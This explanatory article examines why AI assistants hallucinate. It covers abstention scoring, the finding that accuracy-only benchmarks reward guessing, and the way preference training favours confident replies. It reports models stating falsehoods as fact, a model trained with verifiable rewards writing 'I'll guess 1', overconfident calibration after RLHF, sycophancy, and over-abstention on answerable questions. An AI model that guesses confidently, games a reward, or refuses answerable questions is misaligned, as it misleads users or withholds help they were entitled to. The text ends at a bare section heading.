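# Conflicts between training assistants not to hallucinate and training them to be helpful

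## Hallucination, abstention and the stages of assistant training

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a neural network that writes text one word or word-piece at a time. Its developer has trained it further to hold conversations and carry out requests. Developers want an assistant to be helpful, by answering questions and completing tasks, and to avoid stating falsehoods. One reply can usually do both. But when the assistant does not know the answer, it can either guess, which may turn out to be useful, or admit that it does not know, which leaves the user roughly where they started.

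A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three gave wrong answers (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek wrote "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Any of them could have abstained, which means declining to give a definite answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Many papers call this "refusal", which can be confused with safety refusal, where a model declines a request because it is harmful. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), puts both under one heading, although safety refusal depends on a judgement about harm rather than about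 knowledge.

### Four ways a question can end

The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain. Abstention is justified when the model would otherwise have been wrong or when no correct answer exists. Abstaining on a question it could have answered correctly is over-abstention.

Right and wrong answers can be counted with an answer key, but sorting the abstentions is harder because nobody sees the answer that the model held back. Wen and colleagues use human annotators to mark the questions that call for abstention, and count every abstention on an unmarked question against the model. This is convenient but a bit harsh, since a question can have a good answer that a particular model does not know. On such a question, their metrics penalise the model either way, because a wrong answer lowers its abstention recall (the share of questions calling for abstention on which it abstains)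 and an abstention raises its over-abstention score.

A more direct check is to make the model guess. Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini twice on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without special instructions, it answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and left 1.5% unanswered. Replacing abstentions with guesses therefore added about 6 percentage points of correct answers and 56 points of errors. By this measure, a little under one in ten of the replaced abstentions were over-abstention, and the true share is presumably lower because some of the new correct answers were lucky guesses.

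### What each stage of training rewards

How often a model lands in each of the four outcomes depends on its training, which usually runs through these stages:

- Pretraining, on a very large body of text, rewards the model for giving high probability to the word that actually comes next.
- Supervised fine-tuning, on example prompts with the replies the developer wants, rewards the model for reproducing those replies.
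- Preference training, on judgements of which of two replies is better, rewards the model for writing the kind of reply that the judges prefer.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model for final answers that a checking program accepts.

Preference training has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements, then use it to score the assistant's replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

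Pretraining produces hallucinations even when the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, and prove a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear many times in the data. The proof covers a simplified setting and a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. Pretraining tends to produce such models. Later training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain.

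Whether assistant training teaches a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer depends on the examples and preference judgements developers use. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers in its examples, whether they are confident or say "I don't know", regardless of what the model knows. Wen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on examples of abstention makes models abstain more, sometimes too much. They also report that preference training has corrected this excess in some studies but can add to it if the judgements favour abstaining.

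The incentive to guess is clearest in training with verifiable rewards. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, describe the standard set-up, in which the checker marks each attempt as a success or an error and only a success earns a reward. "I don't know" therefore earns the same as a wrong answer. One model they trained this way got stuck on a geometry problem and wrote, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1," which was the best strategy under that reward. This kind of training can also weaken a habit of abstaining that the model learned in earlier stages.

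### When answering pays

How sure should a model be before it answers? Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right. On average, answering then earns

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-L) = p - L(1-p).$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if $p > L(1-p)$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(1+L) > L$, and therefore

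$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, which is 0% for $L = 0$, 50% for $L = 1$, 75% for $L = 3$ and 90% for $L = 9$. Setting $L = 0$ gives ordinary accuracy, which is how most popular benchmarks score models. Under that scoring, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalising errors to control abstention back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition.

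Some researchers leave wrong answers at 0 and give partial credit $t$ for abstaining. Answering then earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns $t$, so the threshold is $t$. The two schemes give the same incentive, because subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which is $-L$ when $t = L/(1+L)$. Arora and colleagues use the partial-credit version, with credit of up to 0.8 (equivalent to $L = 4$) for abstaining.

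The formula leaves two things open. One is the size of the penalty, $L$. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, so no single penalty fits every question. They also note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without attaching numbers. This ranking implies only that $L$ is greater than zero, which is compatible with any threshold strictly between 0 and 100%.

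The other is $p$, which the model has to estimate. Suppose $L = 3$ and a model is 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its estimated score is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ points per question, so it answers. Its actual average score is $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$. A poorly calibrated model can therefore apply the rule and still lose points on questions where it should have abstained.

### Two models on a hundred questions

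Model A answers all 100 questions, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 40. The table gives their total scores under different penalties.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | −100 | −400 |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 0 | −90 |

A has higher accuracy. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, A scores $50 - 50L$ and B scores $45 - 15L$, so B scores higher when $L > 1/7$.

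To see where the one seventh comes from, suppose that A and B know exactly the same things and that A guesses wherever B abstains. A's guesses on those 40 questions then produced 5 right answers and 35 wrong ones, a success rate of one in eight, which is the abstention threshold for $L = 1/7$. B's four outcomes are then 45 correct answers, 15 wrong answers, 35 justified abstentions and 5 over-abstentions.

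However, B is not cautious enough for every purpose. At $L = 3$ it does no better than a model that abstains on everything, and at $L = 9$ it does much worse. Always abstaining can also do surprisingly well in practice. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, scored 36 models on 6,000 hard factual questions with $L = 1$, and calculated that never answering would have placed fourth.

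Two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA closely resemble A and B. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, but GPT-5-mini does once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about one twelfth of the credit for a correct one. Unlike A and B, the two models do not have the same knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues told both to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

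### Three meanings of "hallucination rate"

Researchers calculate hallucination rates in at least three ways, each dividing the number of wrong answers by a different total. The figures below for the two SimpleQA models are calculated from the percentages just given.

| Wrong answers as a share of | All questions | Attempted questions | Questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 100% |
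| Model B | 15% | 25% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 57% | 25% |

Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does the same, and also reports the share of attempted questions answered wrongly, under its older name, selective risk. Multiplying selective risk by coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, gives the share of all questions it answers wrongly. Model B attempts 60% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong, so it gets 15% of all questions wrong. Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly correctly, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, uses nearly the same definition. Other definitions exist, and *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses "hallucination" to mean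 answering when the model should have abstained.

The choice of definition matters because the two rates measure different things. A user who has just received an answer wants to know the error rate among attempted questions. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly instead measures how often the model gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining when it lacks the right one. A model can do well on this second measure and still be a poor source. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, so its wrong answers came to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22 in every hundred questions, which is more than it got right. GPT-5 had about 49 wrong answers for 39 right, a slightly better ratio.

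None of these rates means much without the accuracy or coverage beside it, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about people, places and other entities, found that two older small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave accurate descriptions 38.80% of the time. Their hallucination rates over all questions were 30.00% and 58.67% respectively, and nearly all of the difference came from Llama abstaining more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions on the same benchmark.

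### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for abstaining. One of its questions asks how many pounds of chocolates Marissa and Ruiz make together in 12 hours. No one can answer it, because it gives Marissa's rate only as a multiple of Ruiz's and leaves out Ruiz's rate. Another question asks which joke disappeared from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but hardly any model will have stored it.

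No model can answer the chocolates question correctly, so abstaining is better whenever wrong answers are penalized at all. A model only has to detect that a number is missing, without estimating its own confidence. Whether to abstain on the dragon joke depends on the model, so a training example that correctly teaches one model to say "I don't know" may teach another to over-abstain. The useful next step is to ask the user for the missing number in the chocolates question and to search the web for the dragon joke. Much of the testing has been on faults in the question. Of the six situations calling for abstention in *AbstentionBench* (2025), only questions about events after the model's training depend on what the model could have learned; the others include false premises, missing details and matters of opinion.

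This gives a reason to doubt that training on one kind teaches the other. A model trained on many faulty questions, each paired with "I don't know", learns to look for faults without having to check its memory. The scores that Ren and colleagues report for 18 models are consistent with this, though more clearly for some models than for others. Each model could answer a question, label it as faulty, or label it as beyond the model's own ability. The labels were scored from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines how many cases a model catches with how often its label is right. On knowledge questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning, scored 69.8 at recognising faulty questions and 4.0 at recognising its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. The gap was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 74.2 and 67.4. A low score for recognising limits does not always mean that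 a model guessed, because the researchers found that models also lost credit by abstaining but wrongly labelling the question as faulty.

Unanswerable questions may not form a single kind either. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six open-weight models to detect unanswerable questions. Probes are simple classifiers that here read a model's internal activations before it replies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes carried over well between two sets of maths problems with missing information (0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of passages that lacked the answer (0.77 to 0.90). Probes trained on questions nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, scored about chance on one of the maths sets (0.46 to 0.57).

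That looks like evidence for separate internal signals, but wording explains part of it. A classifier that saw only word frequencies identified the unsettled questions with a score of 0.94, and when the researchers removed such cues from the activations, the probes did noticeably better on the maths problems in half of the models. They leave open whether the signals are separate. Their experiments also test what a probe can read from a model, not what training would change. Ren and colleagues did train models to abstain, and Qwen3-8B got better at recognising both faulty questions and its own limits. But their training data mixed the two kinds, so the result doesn't show whether training on one alone would have improved the other.

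## Accuracy scores and a SimpleQA test of four models

Researchers know many ways to make language models hallucinate less, yet current models still hallucinate. In an April 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to scoring. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so making a model more careful often lowers its scores. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. They had already made this argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

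### The floor set by pretraining

The argument begins with pretraining. Among facts that follow no pattern, the share that appear exactly once in the training text sets a rough minimum for a calibrated model's error rate. The model could have memorised those facts, but their share estimates how much it has never seen. The principle goes back to Alan Turing. If a tenth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then about a tenth of her future sightings will be of species new to her.

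The proof covers a simplified setting in which each question has one right answer, chosen at random. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $s$ the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $W$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ a measure of the model's miscalibration. Then, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

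For birthdays, $W$ is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third subtracts about 12 points for a million training examples, but only half a point for a billion. If $s$ is 20% and there are a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

The bound holds even if the training text contains many examples of "I don't know", but a model can avoid it by being badly calibrated in this technical sense. The preprint's example is a program with a database of answers and a calculator that replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the preprint, that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain.

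### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring rewards guessing instead, since a guess might earn a point and an abstention never does. OpenAI gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

Web search reduces the number of questions a model has to guess at, but a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing. More knowledge won't remove this incentive either, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

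This matters because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. A technique that makes a model abstain more can be rejected at any of those stages, even if everyone involved wants fewer hallucinations.

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a benchmark of their own. Nine of the ten distinct benchmarks on these leaderboards mark each response (or each part of it) as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the widely used multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench, where a model that reports it cannot fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

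The tenth, WildBench, is the closest to everyday use. A language model grades the helpfulness of replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. The researchers infer that an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly made-up answer, but they did not test how the grader treats abstentions.

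The sample is small, with only ten benchmarks, which the researchers picked for their influence. Some have little to do with knowledge. IFEval, for instance, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, which rarely depends on facts the model might not know. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this is a poor substitute for a hallucination rate, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a calibration error of zero.

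Scores that penalise errors have also become more visible since the count. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, as *AA-Omniscience* does.

### Checking two answers against each other

The researchers then tested whether a technique that reduces hallucinations would look worse under accuracy scoring. They used SimpleQA, which puts unanswered questions in a separate category, though people often quote only the accuracy. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while not attempting those it is unsure of.

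The test covered Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each question, the procedure was:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If it judges them consistent, the first answer stands. Otherwise the system abstains.

The idea is that a model which is guessing will often guess differently the second time. For comparison, the researchers averaged the scores of the same two answers without the check. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers ran the tests in February 2026 on default settings and warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison between companies. It is unclear whether one of the models was GPT-5, as the paper says, or GPT-5.2, which is listed in *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to rerunning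 the code that is available in an unofficial copy.

The table gives the results per hundred questions, before and after the check. The first and last columns come from the paper. The middle two are calculated from those by subtraction, so they may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 43 → 52 |
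| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 7 → 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when errors were subtracted. Per hundred questions, Grok 4 gave 13 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones. With a penalty of $L$ per error, that is a net gain if $32L > 13$, or $L > 0.41$. The same calculation gives break-even penalties of about 0.23 for GPT-5, 0.3 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, so a penalty of a little over half a point would favour the check for all four models.

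The check is fairly crude, and Kalai and colleagues chose it for simplicity. It requires extra calls to the model for every question, and it cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives twice. Out of every 100 questions, Claude still attempted 54 after the check and got 20 of them wrong (37%), while Gemini attempted 70 and got 9 wrong (13%). These remaining errors are presumably harder to remove, because the model produces them consistently.

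### Stating the penalty in the question

If an error penalty is applied only at scoring time, the model cannot take it into account when answering. Several exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the instructions. The researchers propose doing the same for models. An "open rubric" question includes its own scoring rule, for example that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer and an error earns nothing. Ordinary benchmark questions, which do not include the rule, have a "closed rubric".

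The preprint gives two reasons for this. First, stating the penalty in the question avoids a dispute over what the right penalty is. If the question does not mention a penalty, a model must behave the same way whether errors carry no penalty or a large one, so no single model will do best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt to each. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. An evaluator can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

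The second, practical reason is that developers could add a scoring rule to the benchmarks they already compete on. New hallucination tests have had trouble attracting attention, and even a very good one would be outnumbered by accuracy scores that favour guessing.

The researchers repeated the SimpleQA experiment with open rubrics, with the credit for abstaining set to correspond to $L = 0$, 1, 3 and 9. These are the scores per hundred questions for the first two values.

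| | L = 0, one answer | L = 0, two answers | L = 1, one answer | L = 1, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

Telling the models about the penalty raised their scores even without the consistency check. At $L = 1$, Grok's score rose from 2 to 22, about as much as it gained from the check under a closed rubric. GPT-5 went from 5 to 18, Claude from 7 to 14 and Gemini from 43 to 46. So these models can, to some extent, adjust how often they abstain to the penalty when told what it is.

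Using two answers raised the score further for every model at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues consider this their main result because a developer who looked only at scores would now have a reason to adopt the technique.

The $L = 0$ result, however, comes from a different technique. At $L = 0$ the model is instructed always to answer, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two responses. The gain of one or two points comes from choosing between two guesses, and does not show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy. The same prompt might also have raised accuracy under a closed rubric, but the researchers do not report that comparison. With an open rubric, the instructions can specify when a model built to abstain should answer anyway, so the model no longer has to lose points for caution on an accuracy test.

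The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at both $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at $L = 3$ means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At $L = 9$, fewer than 90% were right.

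The researchers interpret this as strong overconfidence. Overconfidence is probably a large part of the explanation, but a model could get the same score by estimating its chances correctly and then failing to apply the rule. The two faults would need different remedies and can't be distinguished from the score alone. Asking each model for its confidence on the same questions would help.

### What the instruction to guess did to two smaller models

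The comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows most clearly how an instruction can change a ranking. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for the two models in the GPT-5 system card in 2025, and Kalai and colleagues reran the test in 2026 under both kinds of rubric. All figures are percentages of questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24 | 75 | 1 |
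| o4-mini, closed rubric | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, 2025 figures | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini, closed rubric | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt telling the models to guess reversed their order on accuracy. It barely affected o4-mini, which was already guessing, but it made GPT-5-mini behave much like o4-mini, with nearly as many errors. GPT-5-mini's low error rate without the instruction therefore comes almost entirely from abstaining more often rather than from greater knowledge.

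In the earlier figures, from 2025, the accuracy gap under ordinary questioning was only 2 points, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of questions, compared with 63% in the later run. The models differed in the same direction both times, but by different amounts, so it would be unwise to rely too heavily on any one run.

### An incentive is not yet a cause

The experiment cannot show how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from accuracy scoring. The researchers trained no models, but applied a technique to finished ones and showed that a developer selecting on accuracy alone would reject it. It is plausible that developers select this way throughout the process of building a model, but the researchers offer no direct evidence that they do. OpenAI itself acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and says only that they set the wrong incentives.

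A more direct test would train several copies of one model identically. In each of many rounds, one team would keep the version with the best accuracy and another would keep the version with the best penalised score. If the theory is right, the first team's model should guess more on new questions than the second team's.

Judging by the existing numbers, developers seem able to resist the incentive to some degree. All four companies face much the same benchmarks, yet under a closed rubric Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third. When the prompt told Claude to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so abstaining lowered its score on an ordinary accuracy table by 9 points. OpenAI likewise released GPT-5-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, and presented the new model's lower error rate as progress.

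A defender of the theory could reply that SimpleQA is a poor place to look for pressure to guess, since it counts abstentions separately and anyone comparing models can see the errors. The pressure would come mainly from the many benchmarks that count abstentions as failures. That may well be right, but then the SimpleQA results illustrate the mechanism without measuring its strength. The causal link is much more direct when the accuracy check is itself the training reward, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

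Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited because real users rarely state a penalty for errors. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could follow every stated rule and still guess whenever the prompt doesn't contain one. The researchers suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model judges the stakes for itself, although this brings back the problem of agreeing on how harmful each error is.

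### Whether users would accept more abstention

In September 2025, shortly after the preprint came out, Wei Xing objected in The Conversation that users would leave an assistant that often told them it did not know. If so, better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem, because a company that wanted to keep its users would still have a reason to train its assistant to guess.

The *Nature* paper does not mention Xing's article. OpenAI's post states the opposite priority, that errors are worse than abstentions, but it appeared before Xing's article and so isn't a reply to it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the preprint, likewise expects that an assistant would be very valuable if it could be relied on either to tell the truth or to admit ignorance. That is also a prediction about users, and the SimpleQA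 experiment doesn't show which prediction is right.

With the consistency check, the four systems in the experiment declined to answer between 30% and 49% of the questions, which gives some idea of how much abstention might be involved. Users might give up on an assistant that declined this often.

But SimpleQA is much harder than ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included. The same check would presumably lead to far fewer abstentions on everyday requests. The number would depend on what people ask, so it can't be estimated from a benchmark selected for difficulty.

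Open rubrics partly avoid Xing's objection. A company could ship an assistant that guesses freely in casual conversation but becomes cautious when a hospital's or bank's instructions set a high penalty for errors. The objection would then apply only to the default setting, but most people use that setting, and the company still has to choose it.

An unsure assistant can also say "I would guess…", leave out the doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, rather than guess confidently or say only "I don't know". Any of these replies might keep a user who would have left after a refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues would like benchmarks to handle such replies. SimpleQA's grader has to mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a hedged guess that turns out wrong can count the same as a confident falsehood.

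## Preference training for confident and detailed answers

Xing predicts that users would leave a released assistant that often abstained, but people's preferences also affect a model earlier, during training. Preference training rewards a model for the replies its judges choose. Judges can choose the accurate reply if they can check the facts, but otherwise they have to go by how the replies read. If judges who can't check the facts tend to pick the more confident reply, training teaches the model to drop its warnings, and if they tend to pick the more detailed one, training teaches it to make more claims, including some it has no good basis for.

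### How a choice becomes a reward

In RLHF, a rater reads two replies to a prompt $x$ and picks one. Call the chosen reply $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The reward model gives each reply a score $R$, and developers train it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater would pick the first reply. Equal scores give 50%. If raters pick a confident reply over a hesitant one 60% of the time, the loss is smallest when the confident reply scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, because $\sigma$ of that gap is 0.6.

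Training the assistant on these scores can turn that mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the assistant's starting point. The best strategy under the combined reward multiplies the odds of the confident reply by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so an assistant that began by writing the two replies equally often would end up writing the confident one 58 times as often as the other. DPO aims for the same optimum, but real training usually stops short of it.

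The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the reward only if it affects the raters' choices. Suppose the confident reply differs from the hesitant one only in leaving out "I'm not certain, but". If raters can't tell whether the answer is right, leaving out those words adds the same 0.41 to the reward whether the answer is right or wrong.

Some choices may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a judgement on the spot from cues in the context. In their analysis, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concerned harm rather than facts, but raters who cannot check the facts in a biography presumably rely on cues at least as much. One such cue is length, and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning*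 (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful among the common errors in preference data. Another cue is agreement with the user's view, which produces sycophancy.

### Raters who mark down doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a confidence bias in four public preference datasets, including OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They searched the texts for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Raters marked down doubt but did not reward certainty. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

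These differences are small, and the datasets don't show what caused them. Hedged replies may also have been vaguer or more often wrong, and raters may have rejected them for that reason.

A reward model trained on the same datasets favoured plain wording over doubt much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with differently worded replies. Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful wording would mean that raters pick the plain version 99.7% of the time, but their preference in the data was mild. Poor extrapolation may explain much of the gap, because short questions about capitals differ a lot from most of the training examples. Even so, training an assistant on these scores would penalise it for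 expressing doubt.

Models from that period fit this account. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the fine-tuned model expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. Meta's Llama 2 chat models also leaned more toward certainty than their base models did. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports newer figures but does not trace them to a stage of training. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. However, 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

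### Two copies of one reply

Hedged replies may be worse in other ways, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on two copies of the same reply that differed only in stated confidence. One copy stated a confidence between 7 and 10 out of 10, and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for replies that had lost to another reply in the original comparison. When the researchers attached high confidence to the losing reply and low confidence to the winning one, the reward models preferred the losing reply much more often than before.

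It is less clear how much this bias harms the assistant. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF with the PPO algorithm made calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B are mixed. PPO lowered calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in nine of twelve comparisons across six datasets and two prompt styles. Accuracy rose in most of these cases, which by itself brings a confident model closer to calibration. For Mistral-7B answering directly, calibration error rose on five of the six datasets, but by less than two percentage points each time.

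The ordinary PPO training prompts included no requests for the assistant to state its confidence. When the researchers added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, the harm to calibration was clearer. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's calibration error rose from 19.3 to 26.5 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and from 44.4 to 55.4 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

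Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model further, so that it scores high confidence above low confidence on chosen replies and the other way round on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (from 0 to 1) from the reply, scores the remaining text as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$. The assistant then receives

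$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

A reply that scores one point above average gains another 0.8 if the assistant states 90% confidence. A reply one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence but gains 0.8 at 10%. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, this adjustment cut calibration error to 4.6 points, from 20.8 before RLHF, and the retrained reward model cut it to 12.1. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, stayed close to those of ordinary PPO (8.05 and 7.87 out of 10, against 8.00), so calibration improved with little loss of helpfulness.

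Both remedies use approval of a reply as a proxy for its correctness, without checking any facts, so they will teach misplaced confidence wherever the raters or the reward model rated a false reply highly.

The problem persisted in the next generation of Llama models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction tuning, using the same prompt format. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, calibration error rose after tuning from 34.8 to 64.9 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 17.3 to 21.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning includes several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show whether preference training in particular caused the increase.

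### Helpfulness data, harmlessness data and factuality

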